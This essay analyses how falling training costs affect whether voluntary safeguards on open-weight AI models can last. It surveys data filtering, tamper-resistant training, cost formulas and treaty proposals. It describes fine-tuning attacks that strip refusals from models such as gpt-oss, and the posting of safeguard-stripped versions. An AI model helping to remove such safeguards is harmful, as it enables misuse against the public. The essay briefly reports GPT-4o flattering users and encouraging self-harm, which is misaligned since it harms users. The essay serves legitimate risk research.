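# Falling training costs and the growing number of developers able to release comparable open models

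## Why one unprotected release matters, and how training costs are measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so whoever has a copy of them has the model. Developers including Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released open-weight large language models.

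Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper over time because researchers find methods that need less computation and chips deliver more computation per dollar. More organisations can then do what only a few could before. This is good news for most purposes, but it creates a problem for developers who build protections against misuse into their models before releasing them. If someone else can afford to train a similarly capable model and releases it without protections, a person with bad intentions can use that one instead. How long careful developers could delay this depends mainly on how fast costs fall and how many organisations would release such a model once they could afford to.

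### Safeguards inside the weights

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, block some of their requests and change the model if something goes wrong. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies. It also cannot rely on filters on the model's inputs and outputs, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch them off.

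That leaves safeguards built into the weights themselves. Ordinary training to refuse dangerous requests also changes the weights, but its effect is easily removed by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a fairly small set of examples. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's own gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. A safeguard for open weights has to withstand this sort of fine-tuning.

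Developers can try to keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has nothing to recover. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology and then trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged any document with two or more terms from a keyword list, and in one variant a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The result may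 also depend on how thorough the filtering is. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and that the model's biology scores were about what one would have expected without the reduction.

Tamper-resistant training is applied to a model that has already learned the hazardous material. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) start from a model with an ordinary safeguard and simulate attackers who fine-tune it to recover the hazardous knowledge. After each round of attacks, they adjust the original weights to make the same attacks less effective, while a separate term in the training objective preserves the model's useful abilities. They tested the result against up to 28 kinds of attack and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues say that when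 people other than the inventors test such methods, the best withstand several hundred steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though suitable training data might be harder to get.

Neither method makes a model impossible to corrupt, so the practical aim is to make corrupting it expensive. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who will not spend a large fraction of the original model's training compute, because at that point such attackers "could train their own model without safeguards". Wallace and colleagues gave their simulated attacker a seven-figure dollar budget for compute, but also assumed that the attacker could not train something like gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker never has to spend more on defeating a built-in safeguard than it would cost to train a similar model from scratch, and that cost is falling.

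### Why the least protected model counts

A single open-weight model without safeguards can undermine the safeguards in equally capable models, because the people they are meant to stop can choose which model to use. If nine of ten such models have excellent safeguards, those people will download the tenth. Many other safety measures do good roughly in proportion to how many firms adopt them. For example, most drivers have decent brakes if most car makers fit them.

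Policy researchers make a related point using the term marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the extent to which an open release would raise or lower a risk relative to existing alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing it. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology evaluations, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, and that the company thought the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do. The argument seems fair, but if the release added little danger because similar models were already available, the safeguards in gpt-oss also could not have removed much danger.

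The picture is slightly too stark, because misusers are not all well informed or well equipped. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise. It also describes how ordinary users get around this barrier by downloading a version that a professional team has stripped of its safeguards and posted. If the developer releases the model unprotected, that team's work is unnecessary.

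A model is comparable, in the sense used here, if it would serve a misuser about as well as the safeguarded model would without its safeguards. This depends on what the misuser wants to do, so overall benchmark rank is a poor guide to it. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and compared it with three other open-weight models. The fine-tuned model was about level with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on a test of tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on a test about laboratory protocols, but it clearly beat all the other models on a set of troubleshooting problems. Kimi K2 might therefore be comparable for one purpose and inadequate for another. The other models had no such fine-tuning, so the comparison probably understates what they could do.

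Suppose some developers form a coalition and agree to put built-in safeguards in every open-weight model they release at or above a stated capability level. The coverage period is the time from the first open release at that level, made with safeguards, to the first comparable open release without them. If a member releases the first such model in January and an outsider releases an unprotected equivalent fourteen months later, the coverage period is fourteen months. The members can't extend it by continuing to keep the agreement, because nobody can withdraw the outsider's model. The coverage period is an upper limit on how long the public is protected, because an attacker might remove the safeguards from a member's model before any outsider releases an unprotected one.

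The capability level in this definition stays fixed, while the frontier, meaning the best that any developer can do at the time, keeps moving. Much of the public discussion is about the frontier. For example, people often quote the open-weight lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some capability score and an open-weight model matching it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put this lag at less than a year. But a model that could help someone make a known pathogen remains dangerous after a better model appears. A coalition could include every developer at the frontier and still no longer include every developer able to reach a level that the frontier passed two years ago.

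### How cheaper training spreads a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of the process. It starts with an investment i, the dollars that a developer spends on training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). The investment buys a compute budget b:

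b = f_h(i)

The function f_h represents hardware price-performance, the number of operations that a dollar buys. The compute budget in turn yields a performance p, for instance a certain accuracy on a test:

p = f_a(b)

Here f_a represents algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, including any gains from better data. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

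p = f_a(f_h(i))

which relates performance directly to dollars, provided that the developer has enough data to train on. Pilz and colleagues write the combined function as f_c.

Both f_h and f_a improve from year to year, so next year's f_c is higher than this year's at every level of investment. Each developer therefore gets better performance for the same money, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. If i* dollars are just enough to reach performance level p* this year, the same sum will take a developer past p* next year. Since performance rises with spending, a smaller sum will then be enough to reach p*, and developers who have only that much can reach it too. This is the access effect. Because the same improvement produces both effects, cheaper training does not by itself let small developers overtake large ones.

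In this model, a capability is something useful or dangerous that an AI system can do, and it appears once performance passes some threshold. The paper illustrates the consequences with three actors: a large compute investor, which spends heavily to advance the frontier; a secondary actor, such as a small AI company, which spends moderately; and an individual, who can spend very little. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor can afford to do so first, followed by the secondary actor and finally the individual. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the version Heim and Pilz wrote for a wider audience, the large investor has already reached a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the secondary actor gets X.

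One exception is when extra performance stops being useful. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have improved them little since. At such a ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues, so small actors catch up. Something similar could happen with misuse. If a model already gives all the help a particular attack requires, it can substitute for a stronger model in that attack.

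For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that actors use only models they trained themselves. They acknowledge that none of these assumptions is quite true. Large investors have raised their spending very quickly, but this extends their lead without making any fixed level of capability harder for others to reach. Frontier companies have become reluctant to publish their methods, which probably slows others down.

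The assumption that misusers must train their own models does not hold when weights are open. A misuser can get Capability X once one secondary actor can afford to train a model that has it and releases that model without safeguards, even if training is still too expensive for an individual.

### From falling costs to a number of years

To turn this into years one needs rates. Let C0 be the cost, in dollars, of reaching the chosen capability level when the clock starts. The compute needed for that level then falls each year by some factor, known as catch-up progress, while the number of operations per dollar grows by a factor of its own. Cost is operations divided by operations per dollar, so it falls each year by the product of the two factors. Call the product r. After t years the cost is

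C0 / r^t

and a developer with B dollars to spend can afford the training run after

t = ln(C0/B) / ln r

years. (B is a sum of money, unlike b above, which is a number of operations.)

If a model initially costs $100 million to train, a newcomer with $5 million must wait for the cost to fall twentyfold. If catch-up progress is 3 and operations per dollar grow by a factor of 1.3 a year, then r is 3.9 and the wait is ln 20 / ln 3.9, or 2.2 years. If catch-up progress is 10, r is 13 and the wait is 1.2 years.

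| Years after the start | Cost at r = 3.9 | Cost at r = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $25.6 million | $7.7 million |
| 2 | $6.6 million | $0.6 million |
| 3 | $1.7 million | $0.05 million |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, so it is fairly insensitive to differences between cost estimates, which vary a lot with what they count. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million, counting energy and a share of the hardware's purchase price for the final training run. Pilz and colleagues repeat a report of up to $100 million for the same model. Using the higher figure adds only about eight months to the wait at r = 3.9, and about four months at r = 13. Raising the newcomer's budget from $5 million to $20 million shortens the wait at r = 3.9 from 2.2 years to 1.2.

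The formula counts only the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. A newcomer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs, staff and data, so the formula gives too early a date if B has to cover everything. It also treats r as constant and the same for every developer. Some algorithmic changes are scale-dependent improvements, which save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a developer with a small run benefits less from them. However, a newcomer can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and may reach the target for less than C0 / r^t. The formula estimates only when the cost of compute stops being the obstacle, and a developer who can afford to train a model may still not release one.

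### Two early cases

The paper by Pilz and colleagues opens with two examples of falling costs, both now rather old. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5. A 200-fold fall in four years means an r of about 3.8. The paper also cites two separate trends. Operations per dollar doubled roughly every two years, and the compute needed to reach this ImageNet target halved every nine months. Together these trends give an r of about 3.6, which is reasonably close.

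The fall was not steady. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives a drop from about $1,100 in October 2017 to $7.43, or 148-fold. InfoQ (2022), reporting on the next year's edition, gives a factor of 223 since 2017. If the two figures measure the same thing, the cost fell by only about a third between editions, whereas an r of 3.8 would have cut it by almost three quarters. A coalition that planned around the average rate could be well off in any given year.

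The other example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Training it took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing. Two years later, in *Mosaic LLMs*, Venigalla and Li of MosaicML, a start-up that sold training services, estimated that a model of the same quality could be trained for about $450,000, a tenth of the price. They had not trained such a model. They used a published scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trains on, to look for a cheaper combination with the same predicted error. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. The formula predicted very slightly lower error for a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens, which would need 65% less compute. They based the price on timed runs on MosaicML's own platform.

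The better recipe accounts for a factor of about 2.9 in that tenfold saving. The remaining factor of about 3.5 has to come from cheaper operations, which could mean newer chips, better use of them, or simply what MosaicML chose to charge. The post also advertised the company's platform, so its price calls for some caution. The prediction about quality seems to have held up better. In June 2023 MosaicML released MPT-30B, a finished model with 30 billion parameters that it said surpassed the original GPT-3, according to SiliconANGLE's *MosaicML releases open-source 30B parameter AI model for enterprise applications* (2023). A start-up could now train a model at roughly the level OpenAI had first reached three years earlier, and it let anyone download the weights.

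## The view that falling costs will soon defeat any voluntary coalition

About three years after GPT-3 appeared, a start-up was able to match its ability and gave the weights away. Some researchers expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same way, and their reasoning implies that no voluntary agreement among developers could last long. Much of this case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that a future AI could cause human extinction. They write about governments and do not discuss a coalition of open-weight developers, but their argument about falling costs also applies to such a coalition.

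In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. He imagines a regime in which states forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and verify each other's compliance. He describes fifteen developments that could make such a regime much harder or impossible.

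Continued algorithmic progress is the most relevant of these here. A limit on training compute is useful only while dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to published estimates. At first this brings dangerous models under the limit, so governments have to lower it. Later, people can train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough. Distributed training, which splits one training run across many separate clusters, would make the problem arise sooner.

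Barnett also rates how hard each development would be to reverse. He puts five in the worst category, "almost impossible", including algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Both ratings seem right. A government can search for chips it has lost track of, but it can't make people forget a training method. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so anyone with a small cluster could keep a copy of a released model and use it.

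His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm. A safeguarded open-weight model would meet this definition if an attacker could remove the safeguards, so a coalition's own releases might meet it too.

On this reasoning, voluntary safeguards can't hold for long, because coalition members control their own releases but not the chips other people buy or the methods other people learn. Safeguards could hold if they limited everyone's ability to train, through caps on training compute, tracking of chips and restrictions on research that makes training more efficient. For now, Barnett wants governments only to keep that option open by tracking chips, steering small buyers towards cloud services and keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in few places. He wants them to start early because nobody knows how to recognise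 the point of no return in advance.

He gives no date for that point, and the estimates he cites could put it at very different times. A thousandfold fall in the compute needed would take more than six years at the slowest estimated rate and less than two at the fastest.

### An agreement that restricts research as well as compute

Barnett takes his regime from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary that he co-wrote. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty's main purpose is to stop anyone from building it before they know how to do so safely, though Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce misuse. The United States and China would lead, and each would have a veto. The treaty's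 central limits are as follows.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Operating a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in monitored facilities |

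Under these limits, nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, respectively. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, which many small companies can afford.

Rules about compute would not be enough by themselves, as the limit on clusters shows. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so an illegal run of that size would be impractically slow. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the historical rate the paper uses, then after four years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 18 days. To keep up, inspectors would have to lower the limit threefold every year until they were monitoring people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is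 feasible and think it would be wrong anyway.

Progress can also come in jumps. People who hold this view cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Some approach other than deep learning might need far less compute than anything in use today.

The draft therefore restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into distributed training that could escape monitoring, better AI chips and better ways of making them. An international technical body would decide which of this research states must monitor and which they must ban. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues believe that states could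 verify compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors could interview these people and check that permitted training runs used only approved techniques.

The paper also gives a rough estimate of how long a partial agreement would last. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. This is close to an estimate of a coverage period, because a pause freezes the level that others have to reach. A couple of years is a short time for preventing extinction, but could be quite useful to people preparing for a particular kind of misuse.

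### Objections to the agreement

Scher and colleagues raise most of the obvious objections themselves, so an independent critic might well press them harder.

Enforcement is a serious difficulty. Advocates of a halt concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that states could begin with easier steps such as sharing information. Even willing states would struggle to check on one another. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) report that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development before they could be used. They add that physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent for this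 by accepting intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

Nuclear history is not entirely encouraging. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. If a single outsider can defeat a voluntary coalition, a treaty runs much the same risk. Its members could, however, impose sanctions and, in the last resort, use force, which a group of companies could not.

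The paper admits that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defends it on the grounds that AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one would let the other keep advancing. It cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens worked it out for themselves. The courts never settled whether that was constitutional. The paper also cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. That example is slightly at odds with the idea that voluntary restraint is hopeless. The restrictions would also sacrifice considerable benefits, because research that makes dangerous models cheaper to train usually makes useful ones cheaper too.

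Critics may also worry about concentration of power. The agreement would gather AI infrastructure into monitored sites, track researchers and give two governments a veto over the rules. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this, but think the current path is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest that shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency would limit abuse. This answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, but weaker for someone mainly concerned about misuse of open-weight models, where the alternative to the agreement is that many people have the capability. Such a person could accept everything MIRI says about falling costs and still think the agreement concentrates too much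 power.

Another option is to build defences and adapt, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. But the paper argues that attack may be much cheaper than defence in some areas, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders would win in the end, attackers may get the capability first.

### The argument from diminishing returns

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), researchers at MIT, make a separate argument that does not depend on fear of superintelligence. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, they claim that models trained on small fixed budgets, which they call meek models, will approach the performance of the best models because each additional unit of compute improves a model less than the previous unit did.

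They measure performance by loss, which is low when a model predicts text well, and use a published scaling law for the lowest loss achievable with C FLOP of training compute:

L(C) = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7. The rest of the loss has the form A C^(−α), where C is compute, and halving it takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Now suppose that two developers start with the same compute budget, C0. The first spends the same sum every year, while the second multiplies its spending each year by g_i = 3.57. Both benefit equally from better hardware, which multiplies operations per dollar by g_h = 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which multiply the value of each operation by g_a = 2.8. After t years the difference in loss is

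ΔL = A[(g_a g_h)^t C0]^(−α) − A[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C0]^(−α)

The difference starts at zero, grows as the second developer outspends the first, and then shrinks as both approach the floor. It peaks after

t* = ln[ln(g_a g_h g_i) / ln(g_a g_h)] / (α ln g_i)

years, or about 3.3 years with these values. In the paper's main example, both developers begin with $1,000, at 10^17 operations per dollar. The formulas then give the following figures.

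| Years | Larger developer's budget | Loss above the floor, fixed budget | Loss above the floor, growing budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

By year ten, the larger developer spends over 300,000 times as much for a rather small advantage in predicting text. Gundlach and colleagues say that their conclusions do not depend much on the exact parameters, although an older scaling law with a smaller exponent moves the peak from about three years to about ten. They also assume that both developers train on the same kind of data and that every algorithmic improvement reaches everyone.

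For a coalition, however, the delay in years matters more than the difference in loss, and the same model's results for delay are much less alarming. At these rates, the developer with a fixed budget takes 1.93 times as long as its rival to reach any given loss. If its budget was enough to train the world's best model five years ago, it needs almost five more years to match today's best, and if its budget was enough ten years ago, it needs over nine. The delay grows even while the difference in loss shrinks. Diminishing returns are therefore weak evidence that a coalition will fail soon. Whether it does depends on how fast costs fall and on whether newcomers increase their budgets.

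### From predicting text to dangerous capability

A model's usefulness for crime depends on what it can do, so the argument requires a link between loss and capability. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The larger developer's advantage on the test again rises and then fades. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the advantage lasts longer.

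Their evidence from actual models is mixed. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use had largely caught up with the best on MMLU-Pro, a related test. But this comparison is based on the price of using a model, and a rich developer can sell a cheap one. When the researchers grouped open models by number of parameters, a crude proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They also doubt that their reasoning extends to models that learn from their own generated data or by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). This limitation is serious because leading developers now rely heavily on both.

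*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, proves that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the two developers' scores on it eventually converge. If the measure has no limit, then under mild conditions the scores converge only when it grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

The same ability can often be measured either with or without a ceiling. A coding model's success rate on one-hour tasks can't exceed 100%, so smaller developers catch up, but the length of task it can complete has no such limit. If a task has n steps and the model fails each with a small probability ε, the longest task it completes with probability q has about −ln(q)/ε steps. This number grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so the larger developer can stay well ahead on long tasks even after both are nearly perfect on short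 ones.

Some kinds of misuse have a natural threshold, beyond which a better model adds little. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of guiding a novice through key steps in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers with fixed budgets could eventually train a model that does this reliably. Other capabilities have no obvious ceiling or depend on the opponent, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how well an attack adapts to active defenders. The argument is therefore more persuasive for help with a known pathogen than for cyberattacks against defenders who have better models themselves. Even for help with a known pathogen, neither paper estimates what loss a model would need to reach, and Fogelson and colleagues caution that convergence could be slow, especially if companies keep their best methods secret.

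If Gundlach and colleagues at MIT are right, controls on compute mostly delay wide access to the most powerful models. They describe a "governance window" during which only large organisations have these models and can develop safety procedures for them. After that, they suggest, governments that want to limit access may have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. MIRI's conclusion is similar, though the MIT group also sees benefits in wide access.

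### How growing compute shortens an agreement

An agreement can become harder to sustain even if nobody's capabilities visibly change. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If only the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. This weakens the pessimists' case, because the lead lasts longer than its size suggests. How long the lead would last is uncertain, because Gan took the 12-month figure from another group's scenario rather than measuring it.

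When both countries pause, the gap between them stays fixed, but in Gan's example their stock of compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated one year in and 5.7 months if it cheated two years in.

The countries deter cheating by monitoring each other. Let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret project, in findings per month, and w the number of months in which the other side could still respond. Cheating does not pay if

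m ≥ ξ/w

where ξ measures how tempting it is. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating, so also

m ≤ (C − R)/η

where C is the value of cooperation, R the value of an open race and η the cost per unit of monitoring. Gan sets C at 2.5, R at 1.0, the value of successful cheating at 3.2 and η at 27. Then ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, and both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months, when the agreement stops being worth its cost. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, this happens after 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement never starts.

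Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, but the mechanism is more general. A coalition could see outsiders stay at the same level for a year and conclude that it was safe, even though the outsiders were buying chips and so shortening the time they would need to catch up.

The comparison with a coalition of open-weight developers is loose, because they would agree on safeguards while continuing to improve their models. A member that wanted to break the agreement would already have a capable model and could release it without the safeguards, leaving the others no time to respond. But it would probably gain much less from doing so than a country would from secretly winning a race to the most powerful AI.

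## The view that only a few developers will matter at any time

On a more hopeful view, only a few developers will matter at any time, even as training costs fall. New dangerous capabilities appear first in the most expensive models, which only a few developers can afford to train, and by the time others catch up, the leaders have something better. If the newest capabilities cause most of the harm, a coalition needs only the developers near the frontier, so it could stay small even if its members changed over the years.

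Pilz and colleagues, whose model of falling costs supports much of this argument, point to GPT-4, which was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and showed new abilities in mathematics and coding. They conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders could address the most severe risks, at least for a time. They note an exception for some specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A coalition of companies with large general-purpose models would not cover such tools.

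### The price of the largest training runs

The leading developers' models have become much more expensive to train. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al.) estimated the cost of 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. Each estimate combined the cost of electricity with the value that chips and servers lost during the final training run, assuming they lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the individual estimates but gave almost the same growth rate, a factor of 2.5 a year.

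In 2024, Cottier and colleagues extrapolated this trend and forecast that the largest training run would cost over $1 billion by 2027. Only a handful of large companies and governments could pay that much. The researchers thought this might make it easier for the leading developers to coordinate on responsible practices, but they also worried that the public would have little oversight of so few developers.

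The forecast is hard to assess because companies now disclose so little. *The price of the frontier*, a chart by Dror Poleg, uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. It puts the most expensive known run, as of July 2026, at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. If costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they would have reached about $740 million by then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 3.5 a year, which would imply about $2.6 billion. These figures may disagree partly because the largest recent runs are missing from the data. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

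Rough estimates of company spending also suggest that a single run costing $1 billion by early 2027 seems plausible, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs for released models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026, up from at least $1.2 billion a year earlier. If Anthropic also spent a tenth of that on final runs, they cost about $600 million in six months, spread over several models.

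### Why cheaper training can raise spending

In an essay on DeepSeek's V3 model, Epoch AI argued that more efficient training leads the top developers to spend more on compute than they otherwise would, if two effects are strong enough. First, better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a more capable model (the performance effect). Second, they make AI services cheaper and better, so customers use more of them in place of other things, such as human labour. Many commentators had predicted that the leaders would spend less, after the Chinese company trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models and roughly matched Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

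People often call this the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Epoch AI thinks the comparison can mislead. In modern energy markets, greater efficiency usually reduces total use. Better fuel economy in cars, for example, mostly just saves money. Using water more efficiently, however, has often led people to use more of it.

What matters is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when it becomes relatively cheaper. In the simplest textbook case, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on everything else is proportional to

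p^(1−σ)

where p is the relative price of AI and σ is the elasticity. Suppose the price falls tenfold. If σ is 1.5, the ratio rises by a factor of about 3.2, and if σ is 0.5, it falls by the same factor.

The value of σ can change as a market matures. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold. US spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, but the share fell after the dot-com crash, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. So far AI resembles the period before the crash. Spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms have improved quickly. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that compute costs were falling sharply but total spending kept rising because usage was growing even faster.

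This is good evidence that efficiency does not always reduce spending, but weaker evidence that efficiency causes the increase, since investors might have put the money into AI anyway. Total spending also includes the cost of serving customers, which does not make the next model harder to match. Anthropic's accounts are more relevant, because Tom's Hardware estimates that about two-thirds of the company's compute bill in early 2026 went on training, research and internal use.

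Leaders can lengthen their lead by spending more. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, a newcomer with $5 million would have to wait 1.5 years to match a model that cost $40 million, and 3.2 years to match one that cost $400 million. If costs fall by a factor of 13 a year, the waits shrink to 0.8 and 1.7 years.

So cheaper training by itself shortens the lead, and the leaders have to spend more to get it back. At the faster rate, the leader would have to spend about $250 million on its model, rather than $40 million, to restore the 1.5-year wait. The hopeful view depends on leaders still finding such increases worthwhile and on newcomers not raising their budgets as fast.

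Epoch AI describes how this could stop. If nearly everyone already had a language model good enough for routine tasks, extra compute would bring in little extra revenue, and companies would use further efficiency gains to cut costs. Epoch AI expects instead that AI will become able to do a large share of human work, which would give companies a reason to keep spending. If the market did saturate, the leaders would have much less reason to train far larger models, and smaller developers would catch up.

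### Counting models above a threshold and near the frontier

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models developers will release at different amounts of training compute. Kumar and Manning were interested in the compute thresholds governments use to decide which models to regulate, including the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but their forecasts also help in judging how large a coalition would need to be.

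They first projected the total compute used for AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4 times a year, and historical data suggested 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a weighted average of about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

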